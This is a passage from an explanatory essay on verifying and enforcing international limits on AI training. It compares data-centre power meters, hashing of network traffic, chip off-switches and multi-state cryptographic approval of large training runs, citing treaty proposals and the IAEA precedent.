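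These results come from simulated power data, not a real data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm. The simulated training run accounted for 90 percent of the building's AI power, so a smaller run among many other jobs would presumably be harder to detect. Still, a state could install such a meter without the chipmaker's help, and nobody could use it to steal a model or stop a chip.

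Another method is to monitor the data centre's internet connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a hash and timestamp for all data going in or out. The hash identifies the data without revealing it. The operator later has to show that its declared work accounts for all the recorded traffic. Inspectors would also need to guard the building, because someone could carry data in or out on a drive.

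Neither method would find a data centre that inspectors didn't know about. A FlexHEG that only reports has the same weakness, since a state hiding a data centre would not send in reports from the chips inside.

The claim that verification needs access inside the chip is therefore too strong. Such access doesn't seem necessary for detecting a large training run in a known data centre, though it would give the most precise evidence, which matters most for low limits and for rules about a model's training data. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both the chip-based methods and the outside devices until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that punishes leaks.

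### Detecting a breach without an off-switch

Verification and enforcement are separate jobs, and a treaty can give them to different bodies. The IAEA cannot switch off a reactor. It reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and governments decide how to respond. In late 2002 North Korea broke the agency's seals and expelled its inspectors. The seals did not stop its weapons programme, but the rest of the world knew within days that something was wrong.

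Baker and colleagues describe a similar sequence for AI. If the evidence were ambiguous, inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate further or demand a temporary pause. If the violation were clear, other states could abandon their own limits, impose sanctions or cut off chip supplies. At the extreme, they could attack the data centre. None of these responses requires a mechanism inside the chip, but they could be slow, and some might start a war.

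Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and four include kill switches. They also point out that if all the chips were in monitored buildings, someone could cut the power to each building from a single point. In practice the host government would have to allow this, so it would work better against a disobedient company than against the government.

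The best reason to include an off-switch in a treaty is that it could disable chips that inspectors can't find. A hidden chip with an expiring licence would eventually stop working, whereas one that only reports could keep running for years. However, this advantage would not apply to the millions of chips already in use.

Ansari's political objection to remote disablement applies strongly here, because a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, would hold the control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 percent. Every other country would share the remaining tenth, and many would be asked to accept an off-switch they had no part in controlling, whereas a power meter would not let anyone shut down their chips.

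### Requiring several states' consent

Some proposals would divide control among several parties. Petrie and colleagues suggest that large new training runs could need the approval of several states. According to Ansari, Belfield describes a version in which all the parties would have to sign cryptographically before a large run could begin. This resembles the rule that two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile.

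Splitting a key protects well against theft, as the earlier calculation for five key holders showed, but it does not stop two rivals from blocking each other's decisions. If both the United States and China had to approve a shutdown, the country that had broken the treaty would refuse. If both had to approve each training run, either could block the other's AI industry whenever relations worsened. A majority vote among many countries would avoid both outcomes, but neither power seems likely to let other countries outvote it on something so important.

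A narrower rule might be more acceptable. States could require joint approval only for training runs above a very high limit and let all other work continue. Petrie and colleagues include a category of "irrevocably allowed workloads" that no later vote could forbid. A dispute would then delay new models but not shut down hospitals or banks that used existing ones.

Ansari rates joint approval as speculative and knows of no prototype. Its designers would have to decide which governments get a vote, how they exchange keys and what happens if one stops answering. The last question is especially difficult. If silence counts as refusal, one government can halt everyone's largest projects by doing nothing. If it counts as consent, a cyberattack that silences a government's signing office could get a forbidden run approved.
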